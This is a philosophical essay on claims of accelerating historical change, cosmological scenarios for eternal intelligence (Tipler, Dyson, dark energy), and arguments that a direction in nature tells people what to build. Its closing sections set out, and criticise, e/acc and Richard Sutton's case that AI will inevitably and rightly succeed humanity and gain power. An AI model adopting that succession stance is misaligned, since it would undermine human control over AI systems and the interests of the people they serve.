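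Modis counts no major milestone since 1995. If artificial intelligence is one, and we date it to the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the gap is 27 years. That would count against both curves, because the exponential predicted a gap of 14 years and the S-curve predicts none shorter than 38, even at its peak.

But Modis could count ChatGPT as an early part of his 2033 milestone. He suggests that this milestone could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, together with a human mission to Mars. His milestone for 1900 is a similar mixture of modern physics, radio, electricity, cars and aeroplanes. A milestone can include earlier events if the forecaster decides what belongs in the cluster and then averages the dates.

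Nobody can settle the question by Modis's method yet, because his sources listed most events long after they happened. We would need new lists from perhaps 2050 or later. Those lists would very likely include AI, given how much it already speeds up AI research, but they might date it to 2012, 2022 or 2030, and each choice would give a different curve. The method also doesn't predict what the next milestones will be. One of Modis's sources, the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, added two future milestones without dates: humans devastate the environment, and then humans disappear. Modis notes that some scientists might put these at 2033 and 2078, though he himself suggests teleportation or the creation of life for 2078.

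### Panov and Korotayev

In the early 2000s, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov drew up a separate list of about twenty turning points. It begins with the origin of life four billion years ago and ends around 1991 with the information revolution and the fall of Soviet communism. He found that each period between turning points was about 2.7 times shorter than the previous one, and that the turning points would converge on 2004, give or take fifteen years.

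In 2018 the sociologist Andrey Korotayev fitted hyperbolas to Panov's list and to the one that Kurzweil took from Modis. If y is the number of turning points per year, the results are

Panov's list: y = 1.89/(2027 − t)

Modis's list: y = 2.05/(2029 − t)

Both have an R² of about 0.999, which means the curve accounts for about 99.9% of the variation. Korotayev thinks the acceleration is real, but he expects it to give way to a slowdown around that date rather than reach an infinite rate of change. He also thinks it significant that two lists from different countries agree so closely with each other and with von Foerster's date.

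An R² of 0.999 is less impressive than it sounds because the data cover nearly ten powers of ten. On logarithmic scales that wide, points that all missed the line by a factor of two would still score about 0.99. Korotayev's points are closer to the line than that, but he also chose the end dates that gave the best fit. The lists may agree simply because Panov and Modis both ended with great events of their own recent past, only a few years apart. Panov's list ends around 1991 with the information revolution and the fall of Soviet communism, and Modis's ends in 1995 with the Internet and the human genome.

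### A line that ends where the observer stands

Suppose people remember events more thickly the nearer they are, so that the number of events they list per year at age a is c/a, where c is a constant. The number between ages a and b is then c ln(b/a), which depends only on the ratio of the two. They will list as many events from between ten and a hundred years ago as from between a billion and ten billion. The typical gap at age a is a/c, so

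log(gap) = log(a) − log(c).

On Kurzweil's axes this is a straight line with a slope of one. The gap between milestones shrinks to zero as their age does, and their age reaches zero on the day somebody makes the list. Someone who made a new list a century later would get the same line, but it would end a century later. The same pattern would appear even if important events had always occurred at a constant rate.

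With three events per power of ten, for instance, every event is 2.15 times as old as the next one, and the gap between them is always 54% of the older event's age. Modis's list has 27 gaps over nine and a half powers of ten, or nearly three per power.

We can try this on Modis's own list by moving the observer to the year 1500 and leaving out everything later.

| Milestone | Years to the next | Share of its age in 1500 | Share of its age in 2000 |
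|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 8,200 | 44% | 43% |
| First cities | 6,093 | 58% | 55% |
| Wheel and writing | 2,470 | 56% | 50% |
| Greek city-states and democracy | 997 | 51% | 41% |
| Zero, fall of Rome | 901 | 96% | 63% |
| Renaissance, printing | 316 | – | 59% |
| Industrial Revolution | 123 | – | 55% |
| Electricity, modern physics | 50 | – | 50% |
| Transistor, DNA, nuclear energy | 45 | – | 90% |

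A constant share gives a straight line, and both columns are fairly constant until the last entry, where the gap ends close to the observer's own date. A scholar in 1500 could have used this list to argue that history was converging on 1500, because taking five centuries off the age of a very old milestone hardly changes it. Of Modis's 28 milestones, 18 are more than 30,000 years old, and they would lie on practically the same line whether it ended in 1500, 2000 or 2045. Any date for a singularity must therefore come from the last few milestones, whose importance is the hardest to judge.

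A defender could object that the scholar's list stops in 1461 and that five centuries of progress then filled the space. A fairer test would use lists people made at the time. In 1500 a well-informed European could have named the printed book, the fall of Constantinople and the discovery of America, all from the previous fifty years. Modis puts printing and America in one milestone and leaves out Constantinople. An observer in 1900 would surely have included the railway, the telegraph, the telephone and Darwin's theory of evolution. Modis gives none of these its own milestone, and his list has nothing between 1777 and 1900. Events that seem close together to the people who live through them are further apart in lists made generations later, because many have been left out.

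Adams, a real observer from around 1900, had watched physicists struggle with electromagnetism and radium. He thought people might come to regard 1900 as "the sharpest change of direction, taken at the highest rate of speed" in the history of thought. When he wrote in 1909, history seemed to him to be converging on 1921.

In 2006, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber counted back from 2040 in lifetimes of eighty years, doubling the distance each time, and found a milestone near each date. Half a lifetime back is 2000 and the Web, one lifetime is 1960 and the computer, two is 1880 and the age of electricity and engines, four is 1720 and the beginnings of industry, and eight is 1400 and the Renaissance. At 512 lifetimes, about 39,000 BC, modern humans are spreading across the world. But he also suggested that people, and the history books they write, may give the same amount of space to each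 doubling of distance into the past, which would produce his series whatever had happened. He thought this might explain why there have always been plenty of prophets who say the end is near.

Kurzweil's fifteen lists do not answer this objection. Combining lists removes the quirks of individual authors, such as an excessive interest in flowering plants, but it cannot remove a bias they all share. They all lived in the twentieth century, so recent events looked more important to all of them.

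The defenders have a better reply, which uses quantities that need no judgement of importance. Eden lists computing speed and economic growth alongside milestones as evidence for acceleration. Population is another such quantity, and Yakovenko's figures show a real acceleration after 1700 that can't be an artefact of what people remember. The objection therefore shows that we cannot use the milestones to measure the acceleration or to date its end, but not that history has moved at a steady pace. Population, for which we have a proper count, has visibly stopped following the hyperbola.

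### A trend is not a law

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more general objection to forecasts of this kind. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he distinguished laws, which hold anywhere and at any time if certain conditions are met, from trends, which are changes in one direction during a particular stretch of history. A trend may be explicable, but it lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it, and he thought the central mistake of people who prophesy from history was to forget those conditions. He gave population growth as an example, and wrote that such a trend might persist for hundreds or thousands of years and then change within a decade. His book came out three years before von Foerster's paper and a few years before the growth rate peaked.

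Popper's point allows for forecasts that state their conditions. Kurzweil's law is such a forecast for computing, where firms use each generation of machines to design the next. Its conditions can stop holding, and in part they already have. Good's intelligence explosion requires each improvement in machines to make the next one at least as large. Researchers can check that condition by measuring progress from year to year, without dating milestones such as the invention of the wheel.

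## Can intelligence fill the universe or outlast it?

If intelligence passes the threshold that Vinge and Kurzweil expect, how far it can spread and how long it can last will depend on physics. The biggest unknown is whether the universe will keep expanding. Frank Tipler worked out a form of eternal life for a collapsing universe, which grows hotter and denser, and Freeman Dyson worked out one for an expanding universe, which grows colder and emptier.

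### The Final Anthropic Principle

Steinhart lists three anthropic principles from Barrow and Tipler's 1986 book. The weak principle is that a theory of the universe must be consistent with the existence of the people who state it, and hardly anyone disputes this. The strong principle is that the universe must have properties that allow life to develop at some stage. The Final Anthropic Principle is that intelligent information-processing must come into existence and will then never die out.

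Our existence is evidence for the weak principle, because the past must have allowed it. But it gives us no evidence about the future, since we would exist today even if all life were going to end in a billion years. The science writer Martin Gardner, reviewing the book, suggested renaming the final principle the "Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle". Tipler argued that the final principle is beautiful and that beautiful postulates are more likely to be correct, which Steinhart rightly considers a very weak argument. Johannes Kepler's 1596 explanation of the spacing of the planets, which nested the five regular solids inside one another, was also beautiful, but it was wrong.

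### An eternity before the crunch

Tipler also tried to show how life could last forever. He starts with a closed universe, which is finite and eventually stops expanding and collapses in a Big Crunch. In his scenario, self-copying machines spread life through half of the universe by about the time the collapse begins. The collapse then supplies power. If space shrinks faster in one direction than in another, radiation arriving along that direction becomes hotter, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. The energy of this uneven motion grows without limit as the universe shrinks.

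The universe would end after a finite time, but Tipler measures life by the number of thoughts. Suppose that one year remains. The first thought takes half a year, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The total time is

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 year,

so infinitely many thoughts fit into the year and nobody ever has a last one. Tipler's Omega Point is the state that this series approaches but never reaches.

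In *Time Without End*, Dyson (1979) had already considered eternal life in a collapsing universe and rejected it because it would require infinite energy. If τ is the time left and thinking speeds up in proportion to 1/τ, subjective time has no limit, but the total energy needed grows as 1/τ. Dyson assumed a perfectly even collapse, which does not supply this energy. In an uneven collapse, the energy of the unevenness in a given region also grows roughly as 1/τ, so Tipler had found a source that could meet the requirement.

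Even so, the parts of a mind have to stay in contact, and light has less and less time to travel between them. Tipler therefore needs the direction of fastest collapse to keep changing, so that signals can cross the universe along each axis in turn, and he expects life to steer the collapse with well-timed nudges. The 169th thought in the series would also have to take less than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and no established theory describes intervals that short. Even if each earlier interval held a trillion thoughts instead of one, the total would be 168 trillion, which is still finite.

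Tipler thought our distant descendants could use unlimited computing power to raise the dead. He calculated that a human being has at most about 10 to the power 10⁴⁵ possible physical states. Because that number is finite, an unlimited computer could simulate every possible person without any records of who had lived. But the simulation would also produce an enormous number of people who never lived, each with convincing memories of a past. Nothing in the computation would distinguish your grandmother from countless near-copies of her, so it is hard to say that she would have been brought back.

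In a 1994 review in *Nature*, the cosmologist George Ellis called Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality* "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". The physicist David Deutsch took the physics seriously but rejected most of the theology, since nobody can know what minds in the far future would choose to do. *The Beginning and the End* quotes his summary of the theory as a class of finite universes in which memory, computational steps and energy are all unlimited. Ellis's verdict fits Tipler's claims about resurrection better than his cosmology, which included a prediction that astronomers could test.

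### The discovery of acceleration

The prediction that the universe would recollapse began to look false in 1998, when two teams studying supernovae found that the universe's expansion is speeding up. Supernovae are exploding stars whose brightness shows how far away they are. Astronomers now call the cause of the acceleration dark energy. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) recalls how the announcement turned "missing energy" from a niche idea into a sensation.

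In the simplest theory, dark energy is a cosmological constant, a fixed amount of energy in every cubic metre of space. When the universe doubles in width, the density of matter falls to an eighth, but the density of dark energy stays the same. Matter's gravity slows the expansion and dark energy speeds it up, so once dark energy has the stronger effect, the expansion keeps accelerating and the universe never recollapses. Steinhart concludes that the evidence appears to refute Barrow and Tipler's Omega Point.

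Tipler replied that life would one day cancel the acceleration of the universe's expansion by annihilating ordinary matter on a cosmic scale. Nobody knows how to do this. He was confident life would manage it because he thought the laws of physics require the universe to end in an Omega Point. If we reason this way, no measurement of the expansion can count against the theory.

### Is dark energy fading?

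A better hope for Tipler is that dark energy is not constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, and astronomers use this distance as a ruler to measure how fast space has expanded at different times. DESI's 2024 results hinted that dark energy is weakening, and its March 2025 results strengthened the hint.

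In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) reports that the team put the odds of a fluke at 1 in 50,000. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans is "very convinced", while the cosmologist George Efstathiou says he is even more confident that the interpretation is wrong. But the statistical case has weakened since 2025. In *Study of dynamical dark energy*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) explain that recalibrating one of the supernova samples cut the preference for changing dark energy to 3.2 sigma (standard deviations). Wang and colleagues find a preference of between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma across several samples and formulas.

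DESI's own newer analysis agrees. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) reports a preference for changing dark energy of 2.7 sigma when DESI's data are combined with the radiation left over from the early universe, and 3.2 sigma when supernovae are added. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a preference that strong about once in 140 trials in the first case and once in 700 in the second. Physicists usually wait for 5 sigma before announcing a discovery. The signal also depends on combining different kinds of data, since *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds no significant preference in DESI's measurements alone. However, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) describes a large supernova catalogue that also points to change, and the question remains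 open.

A weakening of dark energy would not be enough to make the universe collapse. According to *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026), a Big Crunch requires the density of dark energy to fall below zero. If the density levels off just above zero, the universe keeps expanding.

| Dark energy | Future of the universe | Tipler's eternal life | Dyson's eternal life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Expansion accelerates forever | Impossible | Impossible |
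| Fades but stays positive | Expansion continues forever | Impossible | Possible if it fades fast enough |
| Becomes negative | Recollapse | Requires much more than recollapse | Impossible |

Some models do predict a crunch. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, combine a negative cosmological constant with an axion, a very light particle whose energy now outweighs the constant. As the axion's energy runs down, the constant takes over. With their best-fitting values, the universe stops expanding in about 11 billion years, when distances are 1.7 times what they are today, and ends about 20 billion years from now. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, gives a 93.8% probability that dark energy has a negative minimum, which would lead to collapse. That figure assumes a particular model, so it is not the probability that our universe will collapse, and measurements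 of the past cannot yet show how far dark energy will fall.

Even the crunch that Luu and colleagues describe would not save Tipler's theory. A signal that left Earth today would cover roughly 15 billion light years, in today's distances, before the end. We can already see galaxies more than twice as far away, so life from Earth could not fill even the visible universe. Tipler also needs a finite universe that life can engulf, but space in the model Luu and colleagues use is flat and may be infinite. They find that the axion's kinetic energy dominates the final collapse, and the physicists Vladimir Belinsky and Isaak Khalatnikov showed in 1973 that a field of this kind can stop the direction of fastest collapse from changing repeatedly. Tipler relied on those changes to keep the whole universe in contact.

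### Dyson's cold eternity

Dyson disliked closed universes, which he said gave him claustrophobia, and thought an expanding one offered life far more scope. A mind in an expanding universe has a finite store of energy, so it must use less and less energy for each thought. Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material. If so, a creature could move from flesh to a body that works at very low temperatures, perhaps a cloud of charged dust.

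He then proposed a scaling law. If we copy a creature so that all its energies are half as large, and put the copy in surroundings at half the temperature, the copy lives at half the speed but notices no difference. Each thought takes twice as long and uses half as much energy, so the copy uses energy at a quarter of the original rate.

Suppose a society lives through a series of stages. In each new stage it halves its temperature and stays there for twice as long as before. It has the same number of thoughts in every stage, but each stage uses half as much energy as the last:

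thoughts: 1 + 1 + 1 + … = infinity

energy: 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2

Dyson's minds would have infinitely many thoughts using a finite amount of energy, because they would think more and more slowly. Tipler's would reach an infinite number by speeding up instead.

The difficulty is waste heat. When the temperature halves, the society produces a quarter as much heat, but a given amount of matter can radiate at most an eighth as much. Below a certain temperature, the society could no longer get rid of its heat. Dyson's solution is for the society to hibernate, thinking for a while and then sleeping while its radiators continue to shed heat. It would sleep for a larger share of the time as the universe ages.

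In Dyson's worked example, both the temperature and the share of time awake fall as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. The rate of thinking is proportional to their product, t^(−3/4), so total subjective time grows without limit, as t^(1/4). It doubles each time the universe becomes 16 times as old. The rate of energy use falls as t^(−9/8), just fast enough for the total to be finite. A society as complex as humanity in 1979 would need 6 × 10³⁷ ergs to last forever. Dyson equates this with eight hours of the Sun's output, though four is closer.

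An immortal society also needs somewhere to keep its memories. A digital memory made from a fixed number of atoms eventually fills up, and Dyson thought immortality hardly worthwhile if it meant erasing the memory of one's origins. He suggested analog memory, which stores information in a continuously varying quantity, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars move apart, observers can measure the angle to more digits, so the capacity keeps growing forever, though extremely slowly, with the logarithm of time.

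Dyson called these conclusions partial and preliminary. They rest on a scaling law that no experiment can yet test and on his assumption that protons never decay. If protons do decay, the dust cloud will dissolve, however little energy it uses.

### The floor under the temperature

A cosmological constant defeats the plan in another way. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argued that no civilisation could have an infinite conscious lifetime in such a universe. The acceleration carries distant galaxies out of reach, so a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of matter and energy. An accelerating universe also has a horizon, and signals from beyond it can never reach us. Quantum theory implies that this horizon gives off faint radiation, with a temperature of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin for the dark energy we measure.

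This is extraordinarily cold, but Dyson's series of stages requires the temperature to keep falling. Once a society reaches the minimum temperature, each thought that erases information uses at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only finitely many such thoughts.

A finite lifetime can still be very long. If a civilisation turned all the mass in our local group of galaxies into energy and used it at that temperature, then by Dyson's measure it could support a society as complex as today's humanity for at most something like 10⁷¹ years of experience. The failure to last forever is a serious objection to the Final Anthropic Principle, but a much less serious one to the hope for a long future.

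Krauss and Starkman also argued that life would eventually end even without a cosmological constant. A digital machine of fixed size can change its energy only in steps, so once it is cold enough, it lacks the energy to take one and freezes. Dyson answered that life might be analog instead, like a dust cloud that keeps expanding so that its energy steps shrink as the temperature falls. This is a good reply for a universe without acceleration, but an accelerating universe still has a minimum temperature. According to *The Beginning and the End*, Dyson's scenario fails if the acceleration continues.

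Another proposal is reversible computing, in which a machine never erases information and so, in principle, need not use up energy. Such a machine could drift through empty space and simulate a universe indefinitely. But a machine with finite memory has a finite number of states, so it must eventually repeat itself, and the inhabitants of its simulation would stop having new experiences. Real machines also make errors, and correcting them requires erasing information, which uses energy.

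The best reply to Krauss and Starkman is Katherine Freese and William Kinney's *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*. It accepts their argument if dark energy is a cosmological constant, but finds that life could last indefinitely with some kinds of dark energy that weaken over time. If the density of dark energy keeps falling fast enough, the temperature floor falls with it and Dyson's stages can continue. The DESI results, if they hold up, may therefore support Dyson's case more than Tipler's.

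### Outwards or inwards

These arguments concern how long intelligence could last, while Kurzweil is more interested in how much of the universe it could occupy. In his sixth epoch, intelligence saturates matter and turns it into computers, and he wrote in 1999 that "the fate of the Universe is a decision yet to be made". Twenty years earlier, Dyson had similarly asked whether intelligent life could break open a closed universe so that part of it escaped the crunch, but he said he did not know.

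Kurzweil suggests that sufficiently intelligent beings could manipulate the laws of physics to their advantage without breaking them. Aeroplanes, for example, fly without breaking the law of gravity. But they do so by pushing against air, and nobody knows of anything that pushes on dark energy. Dark energy makes up about 68% of the contents of the universe and appears to be spread evenly through space.

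The speed of light is a firmer limit. If dark energy is constant, a ship that left today at almost the speed of light could never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 17 billion light years away. That leaves about 5% of the volume we can see, and the share shrinks every year. Most of the universe would therefore never "wake up" unless other civilisations woke it or travel faster than light proved possible, as Kurzweil hopes. If dark energy fades, more galaxies will come within reach.

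Teilhard thought expansion into space was a dead end and expected mind to leave matter behind. Physics sets no limit on such a departure, but it gives no reason to think it is possible. The futurist John Smart's "transcension hypothesis", published in 2012, proposes an inward turn that stays within physics. Advanced civilisations would pack their computing into ever smaller and denser spaces, until they came close to living in black holes. Smart sees a long trend in this direction, from galaxies to planets, brains and microchips. He also thinks the hypothesis would explain why we see no sign of aliens.

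Density is an advantage because signals between the parts of a small computer arrive sooner. A mind the size of the Milky Way would need about 100,000 years to send a signal from one side to the other. But in 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a computer's maximum speed depends on its energy, not on its size. A one-kilogram computer can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Squeezing it from a litre into a black hole would cut its maximum memory from about 10³¹ bits to about 10¹⁶.

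Life inside a black hole would also be brief. Anyone who crosses the edge of a non-rotating black hole as massive as the Sun reaches the centre within 15 microseconds, and even in the largest known black holes the fall takes no more than a few weeks. A civilisation could instead stay just outside, where gravity would slow its clocks relative to the rest of the universe. It would see the distant future after less time by its own clocks, but would have fewer thoughts before then.

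Smart's hypothesis explains the silence from space only if practically every civilisation turns inwards. A single exception that spread at 1% of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in about ten million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

Whether compactness is worth its drawbacks depends on how fast a mind thinks. A mind that runs a million times faster than ours would find a one-second delay long, so it has good reason to stay small. But by Dyson's scaling law, a thought that takes us one second would take about 4 × 10²⁴ years at the lowest temperature that a cosmological constant allows. A mind that slow would hardly notice a delay of 100,000 years, so it could spread across a galaxy and still function as one mind.

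## Does a direction in nature tell us what to build?

Even if intelligence could fill much of the universe, people would still have to decide whether to help it do so. Some writers think nature has already settled the matter. Their argument has this form:

1. The universe tends to produce greater intelligence.
2. What the universe tends to produce is good.
3. We should help to bring about what is good.
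4. So we should help to produce greater intelligence.

The first premise is a factual claim with mixed evidence, and the second is a value judgment. The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morals move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step, and people who argue from cosmic history often leave the second premise unstated. It looks much less plausible when stated, because the universe also produces black holes and evolution produces many parasites, yet nobody has a duty to make more of either.

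A defender could replace the second premise with the claim that greater intelligence is good. This is far more plausible, but the argument then hardly needs the first premise. If greater intelligence is good, we have a reason to promote it even in a universe that tends towards less intelligence.

Someone can also accept the trend and dislike it. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes a 2014 post in which Elon Musk hoped that humanity was not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but thought this was "unfortunately" more and more likely. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. The essay infers that, if Musk is right, humans exist in order to create such an intelligence, but this would follow only if someone had made humanity for that purpose, as a programmer writes a boot loader to start a computer.

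### T. H. Huxley's rebellion

The zoologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Julian Huxley's grandfather, was a combative defender of Darwin, but he argued in *Evolution and Ethics*, his 1893 Oxford lecture, that morality could not be based on evolution. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but so had immoral ones, and the thief and the murderer "follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Explaining how both kinds of feeling arose gives us no new reason to prefer one to the other.

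He blamed some of the confusion on the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. They would be better than an oak only at surviving the cold.

Huxley concluded that social progress requires people to check the "cosmic process" of struggle and replace it with an ethical one. The ethical process demands self-restraint instead of self-assertion, and it aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". A hospital does this, for example, when it keeps a premature baby alive.

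The critic Leslie Stephen replied within months, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, that this was not a cheerful prospect, because a small human world fighting the whole cosmos will probably lose. He may have been right about the odds, but people can have good reason to resist something that will eventually defeat them, just as doctors have good reason to treat patients who will eventually die.

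The American philosopher John Dewey made a better objection in 1898, in an essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*. Huxley had compared society to a garden that a gardener defends against the wild. Dewey answered that the gardener works with sunlight, soil and water, which are as natural as the weeds, so the conflict is between parts of nature, and human sympathy is one of those parts. This corrects Huxley's picture of nature as simply an enemy, but it strengthens his main point, because if nature includes both the gardener and the weeds, studying nature can't tell us which side to take.

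### Moore, Spencer and Julian Huxley

Ten years after Huxley's lecture, the English philosopher G. E. Moore made the objection more exact in *Principia Ethica* (1903). In the chapter *Naturalistic Ethics*, he used Herbert Spencer as his example. Spencer argued at length that some kinds of conduct are more evolved than others, then claimed to have shown that they were morally better. Moore pointed out that Spencer had left out the essential step of showing that more evolved conduct is morally better.

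According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy*, Moore thought that goodness is simple and that nobody can analyse it in non-moral terms. He called attempting this the naturalistic fallacy. His test is to ask whether something with the proposed property is good. If "good" just meant "more evolved", asking whether a more evolved animal is better would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But it is a real question, and people disagree about the answer.

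Later philosophers found a flaw in this test. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, although it was. Perhaps goodness could also turn out to be some natural property, even though "good" and the name of that property differ in meaning. But chemists had to supply evidence that water is H₂O, and nobody has supplied similar evidence that being good is the same as being more evolved.

Moore accepted some links between evolution and ethics. He allowed that more evolved things might be better, or might usually accompany better things, but we would have to decide what is good before we could find out. He also thought evolutionary theory had a legitimate but humble use in helping people see what is possible and how to achieve it. This is the only way a trend towards intelligence could properly guide us. Knowing about the trend could help us work out what we can build and how to build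 it, but it wouldn't determine what we should build.

He also criticised Spencer's view that more life is better, which Spencer inferred from the claim that life is good if it contains more pleasure than pain. But if a thousand people have 50 units of happiness each, their total is 50,000, while ten thousand people with one unit each have only 10,000. The same problem arises for anyone who values minds for their happiness and tries to maximise the number of minds or the amount of computing.

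Julian Huxley tried to answer his grandfather in a 1943 lecture in the same Oxford series. Both lectures appear in Huxley and Huxley's *Touchstone for ethics, 1893-1943* (1947). Philosophy for Life's *Julian Huxley and evolutionary spirituality* explains that he did not believe in a personal God but thought evolution had a direction, towards greater complexity among other things. He admitted that most lineages had not followed it, and picked out the one that led to new possibilities of experience and finally to human beings, who value some experiences for their own sake. He concluded that it is right to realise more of these possibilities, to respect individuals and help them develop, and to build a society that can keep doing both.

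These are attractive aims, but Huxley had to use his values to choose the one lineage he approved of, much as Teilhard had chosen the lineages with large brains. The philosopher C. D. Broad made a similar criticism in 1944. Read charitably, Huxley starts from what people value and uses evolution only to explain how such values became possible. This reading avoids Moore's fallacy, but evolution then no longer justifies his ethics. Nuccetelli notes in *Moral Knowledge* that today's evolutionary theorists can claim to avoid both defining moral terms and drawing moral conclusions from evolution alone. They still need a source of values other than evolution.

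### Effective accelerationism

The most literal modern appeal to a direction in nature comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants technology and markets to develop as fast as possible. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writes as Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue from England's idea of dissipation-driven adaptation that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (the energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. They treat life, intelligence and capitalism as successive forms of this process, and aim to follow "the will of the universe" by speeding it up.

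England's formula compares a change only with its own reverse, so it supports much less than this. Even if the physics were correct, it would not tell us what to build. Thermodynamics also favours graphite over diamond at room temperature, but that gives nobody a duty to turn diamonds into graphite. A forest fire turns stored energy into heat far faster than a living forest does, so if faster conversion were the standard, we should burn forests.

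*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* avoids this conclusion by switching from entropy to utility. It first describes life as turning free energy into entropy, but later wants civilisation to turn it into "utility". A physicist can measure entropy without asking what anybody wants, but utility is usefulness to someone, which is a value the physics does not supply. A reader's comment under the piece imagines a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The joke is fair, since "the will of the universe" could excuse almost anything that happens naturally.

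The movement has a much better argument, which needs no physics. Beff Jezos and bayeslord point out that regulators rely on simple models of a complicated society, that information loses accuracy on its way up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top damages everything below. A society that allows many experiments can adapt when it discovers a mistake. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar case for markets in 1945. This is a strong argument against central economic planning, but it assumes that most failed experiments do limited harm, as when a restaurant that serves bad food closes. A laboratory that releases a dangerous virus can harm people everywhere.

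Critics often accuse the movement of accepting human extinction. A comment on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls this a smear and says Beff Jezos thinks a world with less consciousness would have less value. The commenter thinks the real disagreement is over whether markets automatically keep machines in line with what people want. Trusting markets to do this is much more reasonable than obeying the universe. But markets respond to what buyers will pay for, so they protect only those with money to spend. Horses and mules had none, and their number in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about three million by 1960, while transport improved enormously for people.

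### Sutton and succession

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial, error and reward. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AI or AI-enhanced people will inevitably succeed us. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

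The last step fits the history of humans and other animals better than the history of human politics, where the cleverest people rarely rule. The argument is still a serious forecast, broadly similar to Vinge's, and it involves no cosmic purpose.

Sutton then places the forecast in a four-stage history of the universe. Dust forms stars, stars form planets, planets give rise to life, and life gives rise to designed things. He thinks the fourth stage is special because living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work. People make new intelligent beings by having children, but they could not design one. Once they understand intelligence, they can change it deliberately, and the machines they design can design others.

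This describes a real difference between reproduction and engineering, but it fits present-day AI badly, because engineers understand how a large neural network is trained much better than they understand what it has learned. Sutton can answer that he means later machines. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports his view that language models are a "momentary fixation" and that truly superintelligent agents are several decades away.

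The abstract of Sutton's talk *The future of AI* is an unusually clear example of inferring a value from a direction in nature. Sutton writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, and concludes that we should then welcome it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But inevitability doesn't justify pride. For example, the Sun will inevitably make the Earth uninhabitable, and the sensible response is to prepare for it.

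Sutton's other reasons are better. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton thinks it arrogant to assume that human goals are best, and wrong to keep powerful AI systems as slaves, though he accepts that systems such as self-driving cars can remain tools. He also fears that governments would use safety as an excuse to centralise power. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he would rather people and machines pursued different goals and cooperated where both benefit. These are good reasons to be careful about how we treat AI and who controls it, and they would apply even if the universe had no stages.

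Patel accepted all four steps of the forecast but did not share the optimism. When Sutton said that the current situation was "pretty bad", so he was open to change, Patel replied that a Russian who disliked the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of revolution was coming. Sutton suggested that we could choose to see AI as our offspring. Patel answered that we would not be comfortable handing power to a generation of Nazis just because they were our descendants. He compared a reasonable attitude toward AI to that of parents who try to raise honest children without planning their careers.

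Sutton accepted part of this and added that change should be voluntary. This concession matters because a change is voluntary only if people can refuse it. If succession is inevitable, humanity as a whole cannot refuse it, although some individuals might be able to decide how they live with it.

Rifat also reports a reassurance from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The moa, giant birds of New Zealand, are a clear counterexample. All nine species disappeared within about two centuries of the first people's arrival. The settlers hunted moa for meat and cleared forests for their own use, not out of hatred for the birds.

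### Is it a bias to prefer humans?

Beff Jezos and bayeslord compare a special concern for the human form with geocentrism, the belief that everything revolves around the Earth. They add that humans would not exist if every ancestral species had prevented its descendants from diverging. A philosopher would call the charge speciesism, a word Peter Singer made famous in the 1970s for treating a being's interests as less important merely because of its species. If a machine can suffer, being made of silicon is no reason to ignore its pain.

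This argument is sound, but it shows only that a machine's interests would count alongside ours, not that machines should replace us. Sutton asks us to set aside our human-centred outlook and take "the point of view of the universe", a phrase the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick used in 1874. Sidgwick meant that one individual's good matters no more than another's. From that point of view, more than eight billion people count fully, and their deaths or loss of freedom would be an enormous harm that a successor's greater intelligence would not cancel.

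The comparison with geocentrism also fails, because astronomers could show by observation that the Earth goes round the Sun, but no observation could show that intelligence matters more than kindness. Our ancestors' descendants will usually be glad of any change that produced them. If a nuclear war let rats take over the Earth and evolve into philosophers, they could approve of the war for the same reason.

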